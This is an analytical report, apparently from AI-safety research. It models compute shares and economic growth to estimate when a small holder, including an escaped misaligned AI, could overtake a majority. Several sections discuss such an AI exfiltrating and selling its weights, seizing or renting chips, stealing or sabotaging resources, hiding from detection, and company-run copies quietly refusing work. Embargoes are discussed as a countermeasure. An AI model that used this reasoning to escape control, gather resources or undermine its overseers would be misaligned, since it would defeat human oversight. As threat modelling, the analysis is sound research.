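Private gains tend not to last. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. A lead of six and a half months makes the leader about 3.3 times as efficient as its followers if costs fall 9-fold a year, and 40 times as efficient if they fall 900-fold. A leader with 1% of chips would then have an effective share of between 3% and 29%. This calculation is rough because it combines a lag in one skill with price falls that partly reflect cheaper hardware.

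A steady lead of this kind raises the smaller holder's effective share once, without adding to its growth every year. If the holder stays half a year ahead, its share stays at the new level unless its chips also multiply faster than the majority's. Efficiency alone gives it a growth advantage only if the lead lengthens.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Using the log-odds of that share, we calculate that the ratio of their compute to everyone else's grew about 23% a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips that China makes itself.

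The companies that use the chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These total 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation, assuming chips take three months to install.

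The leading users' shares are rising too. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Spending suggests that these shares will keep rising in 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and each dollar buys more computing power every year.

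In a naive illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples, which gives them about 80% within five years. Because the world total includes their own compute, this requires growth in everyone else's compute to slow sharply. We calculate that it falls from 2.8-fold in the first year to 1.3-fold in the fifth. If everyone else's compute triples every year instead, the two companies have only 51% after five years. The total and the majority grow at nearly the same rate when the smaller holder has 1%, but the two rates diverge as that holder approaches parity.

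Renting also lets the share of compute that someone uses jump. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That single contract moved 1.5% of the world's end-2025 stock from one user to another, more than the 1% starting share that Christiano imagined.

### What the deadlines require

We applied the deadline formula to all five resources, using the majority's growth factors from above. Each entry is the factor by which the smaller holder must grow every year.

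| Resource (majority's growth factor) | 1 year, from 1% | 1 year, from 0.1% | 3 years, from 1% | 3 years, from 0.1% | 5 years, from 1% | 5 years, from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output (1.03) | 102 | 1,029 | 4.8 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| New AI chips (2.5) | 248 | 2,498 | 11.6 | 25 | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| Stock of AI chips (2.6) | 257 | 2,597 | 12.0 | 26 | 6.5 | 10.3 |
| Capacity to run agents (4.6) | 455 | 4,595 | 21 | 46 | 11.5 | 18.3 |
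| AI revenue (5) | 495 | 4,995 | 23 | 50 | 12.5 | 19.9 |

To reach parity in chips within a year, a 1% holder must grow 257-fold, doubling about every six and a half weeks. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch calculates that tripling every quarter would mean about 80-fold growth over a year, which it considers almost certainly unsustainable and which would still be well short of 257-fold. To reach parity in five years, the holder must grow 6.5-fold a year, which is still faster than the roughly fourfold annual growth in OpenAI's computing power.

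These figures assume that the majority's growth continues undisturbed. That is doubtful for chips, because when one holder buys a chip, no other holder can have it. Suppose factories produce only enough for the world's total stock to grow 2.6-fold a year, whoever buys the chips, and the smaller holder starts with 1 unit out of 100. After a year the total is 260, so to reach parity at 130 the smaller holder needs 129 of the 160 new units, or 81% of world production. To reach parity in three years it needs 53% of production over that period, and in five years just over 50%.

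The starting share hardly matters in this version. A holder that begins with 0.1% also needs 81% of production to reach parity in one year, or just over 50% to reach it in five. It needs enough money to buy half of the world's new chips for several years in a row. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, so half would cost around $500 billion a year now and more each year after. A larger starting share helps mainly by making it easier to raise that money.

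An AI could grow faster than chip production allows if it took over existing chips. Uses of compute can expand very quickly this way. Epoch AI reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Twelve monthly doublings would multiply that spending by 4,096, which is more growth than a holder of 0.1% of chips would need to reach parity within a year. But the researchers can expand their use this quickly because OpenAI lets them use chips it already rents.

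### What a copy of the weights is worth

So far, this report has taken the starting share as given. One objection to the idea of an escaped AGI taking over is that the AGI would start with far fewer resources than the company that built it. Xu and Shulman reply that the AGI's own weights are also a valuable resource. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. An AGI that copies itself out of a company therefore takes with it much of what made the company valuable, just as a rogue hedge-fund employee who knows the fund's trading strategies does.

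They give a numerical example in which a company has spent $1 trillion to train an AGI, and the AGI offers its weights to a rival that wants to enter the market. They assume that a monopoly in the technology is worth one to three times the cost of training, that competition halves the profits, and that the rival expects 10% to 50% of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to the rival. By our calculation, the upper end should be half that, or $750 billion ($3 trillion × 1/2 × 50%).

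The growth rate an AI needs to overtake the majority depends heavily on its starting share. If the majority's compute grows 2.6-fold a year and the deadline is five years, an AI that starts with 0.01% of the world's compute must increase its compute 16-fold a year, while one that starts with 10% must increase it fourfold a year.

But the 10% in the hedge-fund example is a share of one company's value. To convert it to a share of the world economy, Xu and Shulman must also assume that the market for such models is a large part of that economy. They expect this if investors see AGI coming and bid up the price of chips and researchers. On their assumptions, a rival would value the weights at 5% to 25% of what a monopoly is worth. For the weights to be worth 1% of the world economy, the market has to make up between 4% and 20% of it. For them to be worth 10%, the market has to make up at least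 40%.

The market is nowhere near that size yet. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $105 billion a year, and 5% to 25% of that is $5 billion to $26 billion, or between 0.004% and 0.02% of the world's $118 trillion output. The same income would buy a larger share of compute. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site. At that price, and with the stock we projected for the end of 2026, $5 billion to $26 billion a year rents roughly 0.2% to 1% of the world's AI compute. This estimate is too high because it treats revenue as profit. Still, it suggests that a starting share of 0.1% to 1% of compute is plausible for an escaped frontier model that finds a willing buyer, while 10% is not, at least with today's market.

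There are also reasons to discount the sale price. Ben Pace, a commenter, points out that competition between two sellers can cut profits by much more than half, since each can undercut the other until prices reach the cost of production. Xu agrees that in theory the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer, which is very low for software, but says he looked briefly for data and found none. The weights also lose value quickly. If open-weight models catch up in about half a year, a buyer is paying only for that lead, since similar models will then be free.

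When an AI steals the weights, the company it left still has its own copy. The AI is then as efficient as the company, so the two efficiencies cancel in the formula for efficiency and the ratio is again just a ratio of chips. The weights raise the AI's share only if it can trade them for chips, money or help.

### Whether resources are one quantity

Two other commenters reject the whole approach. Donald Hobson objects that the argument depends on an agent's resources being a well-defined amount that can grow only slowly, by reinvestment, and on a large holder being able to withstand any sabotage by a small one. He thinks this is plainly untrue. Money can nominally belong to one party while it benefits another, and taking over the world might depend on being first to invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which might need only insight and common laboratory equipment. Daniel Kokotajlo agrees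 and cites the conquistadors as evidence of what a few people can do against many.

Theft and destruction can be included in the arithmetic as changes in the size ratio. If an AI with 1% of resources steals a tenth of everything the majority has, its share rises to 10.9% and the number of doublings it needs to reach parity falls from 6.6 to 3.0. Destruction is much less effective. Destroying half of the majority's resources saves the AI only one doubling, and to reach parity by destruction alone it would have to destroy 99% of them.

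Kokotajlo also points out that the company's own copy of the AGI might refuse to work or quietly undermine its plans. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025, and roughly half of that served customers. A single model serving all those customers would run on 5% to 7% of the world's AI compute without having escaped. Suppose such a model runs on 6% of the world's compute and also has a 1% foothold outside. If the copies inside the company stop working, the majority loses little, and the outside AI saves less than a tenth of a doubling. If the AI gains control of the company's chips that it runs on, it has 7% and needs 3.7 doublings instead of 6.6. Running on those chips is far from controlling them, though, because the owners can presumably still switch them off.

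Kokotajlo goes further and suggests that no amount of money may be enough to make the company's copy work fully for the company. In that case, he thinks, the escaped AI probably wins however rich the company is. The AI would have an efficiency gain that the majority lacks, because the majority has to use older models that it trusts. If the cost of a given performance falls 9-fold a year, using models about two years out of date would cancel a 99-fold advantage in chips. At 900-fold a year, a lag of about eight months would be enough. These lags are short enough to make his point serious. The calculation applies only if nobody in the majority can get useful work out of newer models, and only as far as cheaper performance can substitute for greater ability.

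A size ratio doesn't describe Hobson's nanotechnology example. If one discovery decides the outcome, it matters who makes it first, and a holder's share affects only the odds of being first. A size ratio doesn't describe his other example either, in which a carefully written message leads military commanders to fire nuclear weapons where the AI wants, while they believe the idea is their own.

Outside such cases, how useful a single number is depends on whether the AI can trade one resource for another. Market prices are a reasonable way to add up chips, electricity and labour for a company that can buy all of them. But suppliers may refuse to deal with an escaped AI, or a government may seize what it buys. Xu and Shulman themselves say that distrust of a rogue AGI and legal action over pirated technology could hold back a buyer of its weights. If the AI can't trade, we need a separate calculation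 for each resource it can't do without, and it reaches parity only when it has caught up in all of them.

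## Working out what explosive growth does to the required edge

The growth factor that a smaller holder needs to reach parity is a multiple of the majority's, so a boom in the majority's economy makes the majority safer if the smaller holder's growth has a ceiling. But if the boom also speeds up the smaller holder's growth, parity can come in fewer years than it would in a slow economy.

### Forecasts of explosive growth

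*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At that pace the economy doubles every 2.6 years instead of every 23. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds that output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster doesn't count.

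Davidson's argument starts from the history of world output, whose growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. One explanation is a feedback loop in which more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880 people in richer countries had fewer children as output rose, which broke the loop, and output per person in the leading economies has since grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year. AI that can replace people in both production and research might restore the loop, because extra output can pay for extra AI workers. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even.

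In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, growth becomes explosive without any new ideas, because the economy invests part of its output in machines and AI workers. They estimate that hardware with the computing power of a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI software used that hardware as efficiently as the brain does, growth would exceed 30% a year once the economy saved about 20% of its output, which is in line with past saving rates in Western countries.

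Published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade still range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Much of the disagreement is about bottlenecks. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so the scarcest ones, the "weak links", limit total output. In this model, infinite productivity in a third of the economy would raise output by less than 20%. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

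Bottlenecks matter much less in Epoch AI's GATE model of AI automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the model exceeds 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year at roughly 50% to 70%. With extra obstacles to investment and to changing jobs, the model still gives 12% growth when 40% of tasks are automated. But Potlogea and Ho think the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely to come true, and they warn against confidence in either direction.

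Researchers also disagree about how much depends on automating research. In an earlier review, Trammell and Korinek found that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not be. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that only a little more automation might be needed. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning that growth becomes infinite, within six years. Such models usually assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI disputes this in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work usefully, but it still considers a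 technological explosion probable.

The leading sceptics accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say that it would need five things at once:

- fast automation across the whole economy
- continued high spending on the things that AI automates
- buyers for the output, and firms willing to invest to produce it
- no AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value
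- explosive technological progress from automated research.

They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. Even that would make people about twice as rich in 15 years. They have also bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. In Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, US growth reaches 15% only in the most extreme of three scenarios, where AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought that scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

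In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year. Economists expected only 3.5% by 2050 even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, their reasons include the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. The survey also found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive, so faster progress in AI may not settle the disagreement.

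An aligned boom also requires AI that the majority can trust. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compared an economy that uses AI only as a tool with one that lets autonomous agents replace workers. The agents added 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth on average, and 25 points or more by 2045 in simulations where they made up at least 90% of the research workforce. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and aligned. A majority that doesn't trust its AI enough to let it work autonomously would give up much of this growth.

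### How much the required growth rises

To reach parity in ten years, a 1% holder needs a yearly growth factor 1.58 times the majority's, and a 0.1% holder needs one 2.00 times the majority's. We applied these multipliers to the forecasts, assuming that the American forecasts describe the majority.

| Majority's yearly growth | Basis | Required growth from 1% | Required growth from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
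| 2.5% | Median forecast in Karger and colleagues | 62% | 104% |
| 4.5% | Baseline of Moll and Imas | 65% | 108% |
| 15% | Extreme scenario of Anthropic | 82% | 129% |
| 30% | Threshold for explosive growth | 106% | 159% |
| 100% | Output doubles every year | 217% | 299% |

The difference between the median forecast and the sceptics' baseline hardly matters here. Even a jump in annual growth from 2.5% to 30%, which would be the greatest acceleration in economic history, raises the growth that a 1% holder needs from 62% to 106% a year. Whether this makes parity harder to reach depends on whether the boom leaves the smaller holder's own growth unchanged, raises it in proportion, or raises it just enough to keep the same edge.

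### A ceiling on the smaller holder's growth

Suppose that the smaller holder can at most quadruple its resources each year, whatever the majority does. This is about as fast as OpenAI's computing power has been growing. The time to parity is then

ln(r) / (ln(4) − ln(M)),

where M is the majority's growth factor.

| Majority's growth factor | Years from 1% | Years from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 (world economy today) | 3.4 | 5.1 |
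| 1.3 (explosive growth) | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 2.6 (stock of AI chips) | 10.7 | 16.0 |
| 3.5 | 34 | 52 |
| 4.6 (capacity to run agents) | never | never |

A boom protects the majority here only if it is fast compared with the ceiling on the smaller holder's growth. Explosive growth of 30% a year delays parity for a 1% holder by about eight months. The delay becomes long only as the majority's growth approaches fourfold a year. Above that rate, the smaller holder's share shrinks. If the majority grows 4.6-fold a year, for example, a 1% share falls to about 0.5% in five years.

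The ceiling and the majority's growth have to refer to the same resource. If the smaller holder quadruples its raw computing power and buys chips as good as the majority's, better chips raise both sides' agent capacity by the same factor, and parity still comes after 10.7 years. Parity is impossible only if the smaller holder can't expand its agent capacity more than fourfold.

This case applies only if the ceiling limits the smaller holder alone. If data centres take years to build for everyone, the delay slows the majority too. An AI in hiding has limits of its own, since it can't place large orders or build a power station without attracting attention. It may also have trouble hiring people, in which case relying on people for some tasks would slow it more than it would the majority.

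Trade tends to remove such a ceiling. Forethought points out that when countries trade extensively, their economies grow as a single unit. An AI that can buy whatever the majority produces would therefore benefit from the majority's growth, while one that has to make everything itself would not.

A holder at its ceiling can still gain on the majority by slowing it down. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm. In the table, if sabotage permanently lowered the majority's growth factor from 4.6 to 2.6, the time needed to overtake it would change from "never" to 10.7 years.

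### A fixed rate multiple

The boom has the opposite effect if the smaller holder's growth rate is always a fixed multiple of the majority's. Call this multiple k, and let g be the majority's growth rate, measured as the logarithm of its yearly growth factor. The smaller holder grows at k × g, so its edge is (k − 1) × g, which rises as g rises.

It helps to measure time in doublings of the majority instead of years. Each time the majority doubles once, the smaller holder doubles k times, so it gains k − 1 doublings. From a size ratio of r it has to gain log₂(r) doublings, which is 6.6 from a 1% share and 10.0 from 0.1%. Parity therefore comes after

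log₂(r) / (k − 1) doublings of the majority.

The majority's growth rate is not in this formula. It only determines how long each doubling takes, which is 23.4 years at 3% annual growth, 2.6 years at 30% and 8.7 months at 2.6-fold growth. We calculated the times for a 1% share.

| Rate multiple (k) | Majority doublings to parity | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth | Years at 2.6-fold growth |
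|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66 | 1,555 | 175 | 48 |
| 1.5 | 13.3 | 311 | 35 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 155 | 17.5 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 78 | 8.8 | 2.4 |

A boom from 3% to 30% growth cuts the time to parity by a factor of nearly nine in every row. For example, the holder with an ordinary commercial advantage grows by 5% a year against the majority's 3% and needs 239 years to reach parity from 1%. Its continuously compounded growth rate is 1.65 times the majority's. If it keeps that multiple while the majority grows by 30% a year, it grows by 54% and reaches parity in 27 years. In both economies, the majority's resources double about ten times before parity.

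Erdil and Besiroglu's model of investment in AI workers shows how this could happen. If equipment wears out slowly, the growth rate in their model is proportional to the share of output saved and inversely proportional to the cost of an AI worker raised to the power 0.7. By our calculation, halving that cost raises the growth rate by about 62%. If both holders can buy AI workers at the lower price, both growth rates rise by this percentage, so the ratio between them stays the same. A smaller holder that reinvests a larger share of its income than the majority would therefore keep growing faster by the same multiple. Similarly, a virus variant that passes from person to person more quickly than older strains gains a larger advantage when the whole epidemic speeds up.

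Counting doublings also works when growth accelerates from year to year, as long as k stays the same. But k may change if a holder's growth rate depends on its size.

Fewer years to parity means less time for processes tied to the calendar, such as court cases, elections and international negotiations. With a multiple of 2, the majority has about 155 years to notice and respond if it grows by 3% a year, but less than five if it grows 2.6-fold a year. AI might also speed up the response. If the majority could find and shut down misaligned AI systems within a fixed number of doublings of its own resources, it would be no worse off in a boom.

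### A fixed edge

If the smaller holder's annual growth factor is always the same multiple of the majority's, the date of parity doesn't depend on how fast the majority grows. A 1% holder whose growth factor is 1.5 times the majority's reaches parity in 11.3 years. To keep that edge, it must grow by 55% a year if the majority grows by 3%, 3.9-fold if the majority grows 2.6-fold, and 6.9-fold if the majority grows 4.6-fold.

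This happens when the advantage comes from something that takes the same proportion of a holder's resources every year, however fast those resources grow. An example is a yearly tax of 10% on the value of everything a holder owns, which the majority pays and the smaller holder evades. If the two otherwise grow at the same rate, the smaller holder gains on the majority by a factor of 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 each year, and a holder starting with a 1% share catches up in 44 years. A private technique that improves by a steady percentage each year would have the same effect.

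If the tax falls on growth instead of wealth, the smaller holder's growth rate is again a fixed multiple, k, of the majority's. If the majority loses a tenth of its growth rate to the tax and the smaller holder loses nothing, k is 1 / 0.9, or 1.11. The two then reach parity after the majority's resources have doubled about 60 times, which takes a very long time in a slow economy and much less in a boom.

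### Telling the cases apart

We can't determine which case applies from a single measurement. If a holder of 1% of resources grows by 20% a year and the majority grows by 10%, they reach parity in 53 years. Suppose a boom then raises the majority's growth to 30%. We calculated the new time to parity in each case, again starting from 1%.

| What stays the same | Smaller holder's growth during the boom | Years to parity |
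|---|---|---|
| Its growth factor, because it is at its ceiling | 20% | never |
| Its edge | 42% | 53 |
| Its rate multiple | 65% | 19 |

Before the boom, all three assumptions fit the data equally well. To choose between them, an observer has to see how the smaller holder's growth responds when the majority's growth changes, or know where the smaller holder's advantage comes from.

A misaligned AI could also move from one case to another. While it passes for an ordinary customer or company, it can buy the same chips as everyone else, and a higher rate of reinvestment may give it a fixed multiple. If it has to hide, it may hit a ceiling. Once people discover it and suppliers refuse to sell to it, its growth may stop.

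### A holder cut off from new supply

A holder that keeps what it has but can't add to it, like the AI that seizes chips and then acquires no more, loses half its share each time the total doubles. After ten doublings, a 1% share is down to about 0.001%. The share halves every 23 years in an economy that grows 3% a year, every 2.6 years at 30%, and every 8.7 months if the total grows 2.6-fold a year, like the stock of AI chips.

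A boom therefore makes exclusion a much stronger defence. Suppose a misaligned AI has reached 20% of the total before the majority cuts it off. To bring its share back down to 1%, the total has to grow 20-fold. That takes 101 years at 3% annual growth, 11 years at 30%, and just over three years if the total grows 2.6-fold each year.

Wear also shrinks the AI's share. If a tenth of its equipment fails each year and it can't get replacements, its share halves in about five years even at 3% annual growth. At 2.6-fold annual growth, wear matters less, shortening the halving time from 8.7 months to 7.8.

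Dilution affects only the resources that the majority can withhold. Having its own factories or a seller willing to break the embargo would help the AI escape dilution. Published software improvements don't help it do so, because they benefit everyone equally.

### Limited room to grow

So far, a smaller holder with any multiple above 1 eventually reaches parity, because growth can go on for as long as necessary. In practice the majority may run out of land, energy or materials first. If it has only N doublings left, and both holders stop growing when it does, then the smaller holder has to gain its log₂(r) doublings within that limit. Since it gains k − 1 with each doubling of the majority, it needs

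k ≥ 1 + log₂(r) / N.

Nobody knows what N is. Erdil and Besiroglu found that people who expect physical limits to stop explosive growth have not said convincingly how much growth those limits would allow. We can illustrate the condition with ten doublings, which is roughly a thousandfold expansion, and thirty, which is roughly a billionfold.

With ten doublings left, a 1% holder needs a rate multiple of at least 1.66 and a 0.1% holder needs 2.00. With thirty left, the requirements fall to 1.22 and 1.33. With a lower multiple, the smaller holder doesn't reach parity before growth ends. We calculated the final share of a holder that starts at 1%.

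| Rate multiple (k) | Final share after 10 majority doublings | Final share after 30 majority doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2% | 7% |
| 1.25 | 5% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 91% | almost 100% |

The more the world grows, the smaller the growth-rate advantage the smaller holder needs to overtake the larger one. If the smaller holder's growth rate is 1.25 times the larger holder's, it ends up with a twentieth of the total after the world grows a thousandfold, and nearly two thirds after the world grows a billionfold.

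The requirement is a little stricter if the limit applies to the total instead of the majority, because at parity the smaller holder has half of the total. If the total can double ten times, the majority can double only about nine times before parity, and a 1% holder needs a multiple of 1.74 instead of 1.66.

With a fixed multiple, a boom doesn't change any of these final shares, because the same doublings just happen sooner. With a fixed edge it does, because the smaller holder gains on the majority by the same factor each year, and a boom leaves fewer years before the room for growth runs out. For example, a 1% holder that grows 1.5-fold a year relative to the majority needs 11.3 years to reach parity. If the majority has ten doublings left and grows by 30% a year, those doublings last 26 years. If the majority grows 2.6-fold a year, they last only 7.3 years, and the smaller holder stops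 at a share of 16%.

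## Calculating the contest when larger holders grow faster

When growth is superexponential, an economy's growth rate rises with its size. A holder with 1% of resources then has less than the majority and therefore also grows more slowly.

### A leader that pulls away

Forethought uses superexponential growth to argue that one country might outgrow the rest of the world. Once AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output. In the simplest version of the argument, countries neither trade nor learn from each other, and each one follows the equation

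Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − c × Y₀ × t),

where Y₀ is the country's output at the start, t is the time in years and c is a constant. (Forethought writes the constant as k, which here already stands for the rate multiple.) The growth rate is always c times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast.

In Forethought's example, the United States has eight times the output of the United Kingdom. We applied the equation to this example and chose c so that the American growth rate starts at 3%, which makes the British rate start at 0.4%.

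| Year | United States | United Kingdom | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.00 | 8 |
| 10 | 11.4 | 1.04 | 11 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.08 | 18.5 |
| 30 | 80 | 1.13 | 71 |
| 33 | 800 | 1.14 | 701 |

With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would have stayed at 8. Here the leader has more than 99% of the combined output after 33 years.

Four months later, the equation gives infinite American output. No real economy can do that, so the equation can only apply until growth meets some limit. Forethought thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to become nearly the whole world economy. It considers this plausible because at the limits of technology both mental labour and physical infrastructure might double within weeks.

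### The advantage a smaller holder needs

Forethought's equation is one case of a more general one,

dX/dt = c × X^(1 + φ),

where X is what a holder has, dX/dt is the speed at which it grows, and φ (the Greek letter phi) sets how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing by X gives the growth rate, c × X^φ. If φ is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Forethought's version. If φ is 0.5, a holding has to quadruple for its growth rate to double. If φ is 0, size has no effect and growth is exponential.

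The constant c measures efficiency, or how fast a holder of a given size grows. Let E be the smaller holder's efficiency divided by the majority's. It is the growth advantage the smaller holder would have over a rival of its own size. If neither side trades with the other, the smaller holder's growth rate is

k = E / r^φ

times the majority's, where r is the size ratio. It grows faster than the majority only if E is greater than r^φ.

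The starting value of k determines who wins, as long as efficiencies don't change. If k starts below 1, the majority pulls ahead, which raises r and lowers k further. If k starts above 1, r falls and k rises, so the smaller holder gains on the majority faster and faster.

That leaves the possibility that the majority's output becomes infinite before the smaller holder catches up. To rule it out, we can plot X to the power −φ instead of X, which turns each curve into a falling straight line. A line that reaches zero means infinite output. Measured in units of the majority's starting size, the majority's line starts at 1 and falls by φ × g a year, where g is its growth rate at the start. The smaller holder's line starts higher, at r^φ, and falls E times as steeply. The lines cross at parity, after

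(r^φ − 1) / (φ × g × (E − 1)) years.

The smaller holder's line reaches zero first exactly when E is greater than r^φ, and it therefore crosses the majority's line on the way. We calculated this threshold for several values of φ.

| φ | Growth in size that doubles the growth rate | Advantage needed from 1% | Advantage needed from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 99-fold | 999-fold |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 10-fold | 32-fold |
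| 0.25 | 16-fold | 3.2-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 0.1 | 1,024-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 0 | none | any advantage | any advantage |

Small differences around the threshold have large effects. Suppose a holder starts with a 1% share, φ is 0.5, and the majority starts at 3% growth. After 60 years, the holder's share falls to 0.3% with a 9-fold advantage, just below the threshold, but rises to 25% with an 11-fold advantage, and in the 11-fold case it reaches parity about seven months later. With a 20-fold advantage, the holder starts out growing about twice as fast as the majority and reaches parity in 32 years. If its growth rate stayed at twice the majority's, reaching parity would take about 155 years.

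To meet the 99-fold threshold, the smaller holder only has to grow as fast as the majority from the outset, which is less demanding than it sounds. New companies often grow faster than the economy around them. They can do this because they trade with it and use its technology, so their growth doesn't depend only on their own size.

### When size slows growth

If φ is negative, larger holders grow more slowly and the smaller one catches up without any advantage. Chemists have observed this in molecules that copy themselves. Meszéna and Szathmáry describe short DNA-like chains that replicate without enzymes at a speed proportional to the square root of their number, so φ is −0.5. They contrast the result, "survival of everybody", with survival of the fittest.

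We calculate that at this value of φ, a holder that starts with 1% and is as efficient as the majority has about 12% by the time the majority has doubled once, and 49% after ten doublings. Its share never passes 50%. If it is twice as efficient, its share levels off at 80%, because the majority's growth speeds up relative to the smaller holder's as the majority's share falls.

*On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts* (2023) finds a similar divide among chemical species that speed up their own production and compete for one resource. Exponentially growing species exclude each other, while species that grow less than exponentially can coexist and never die out. So an advantage changes the final shares when φ is below 0, but when φ is 0 or higher, a large enough advantage gives its holder nearly everything.

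### What φ might be for AI

One reason to expect a positive φ in an economy run by AI is that a developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Epoch AI points out that doubling the number of chips lets a developer run twice as many copies and train a better model, so each copy does more. Output therefore more than doubles if prices stay the same.

Epoch AI estimates the size of this effect from how developers can trade training compute against the compute used to run models. A model with ten times the training compute can often match a smaller model's results while using about a tenth of the compute to run, though the exact ratio is quite uncertain. At that ratio, output is proportional to training compute multiplied by running compute.

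In Epoch AI's simplified economy, AI systems make chips and use them all for training or for making more chips. Epoch AI says informally that each doubling of chips also doubles training compute, which doubles the growth rate, so φ would be 1. When we solve its equations for the long run, we get a φ of 0.5. Training compute accumulates, and much of it comes from earlier periods when the economy had fewer chips, so it grows only as the square root of the chip stock.

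By this estimate, an isolated holder with 1% of chips would need to be between 10 and 99 times as efficient as the majority. The effect can't last forever, because every task takes some minimum amount of computing, however well trained the model is. Epoch AI expects it to last for some number of doublings. After that, φ drops to 0 in this model, and any lasting advantage is again enough for the smaller holder to overtake the larger one.

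### Trade joins the economies

Forethought's first objection to its own argument is that countries trade. Trading partners grow as a single unit, so the larger trading bloc grows faster, not the larger country.

When two holders trade, the general equation sets each one's growth rate to its own efficiency times the size of the joint economy raised to the power φ. The size term is the same for both and cancels, so the rate multiple k equals E. Partners with equal efficiency therefore keep their shares, even if growth is explosive. A smaller holder that is twice as efficient grows twice as fast, and from a 1% share it reaches parity after the majority has doubled 6.6 times. Without trade and with φ at 1, the same holder would start out growing at a fiftieth of the majority's rate and fall further behind.

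Trade therefore removes the smaller holder's handicap, and the majority can restore it by refusing to trade. Refusing works only until the size ratio drops below E^(1/φ), after which the smaller holder grows faster even without trade. We calculated the share at which this happens.

| Smaller holder's efficiency advantage (E) | φ = 1 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
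| 1.5 | 40% | 31% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% | almost 0% |

The first row matches Forethought's conclusion that a country acting alone needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about 25%, so a bloc of all the other countries, with 75%, would outgrow it. Forethought thinks a lead in AI might raise the US share above half, much as Britain's share rose in the industrial revolution. It also notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

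When the size effect is weak, the majority has little time to act. If φ is 0.1 and a misaligned AI is twice as efficient as everyone else, an embargo fails once the AI holds 0.1% of resources, provided it can make what it needs itself.

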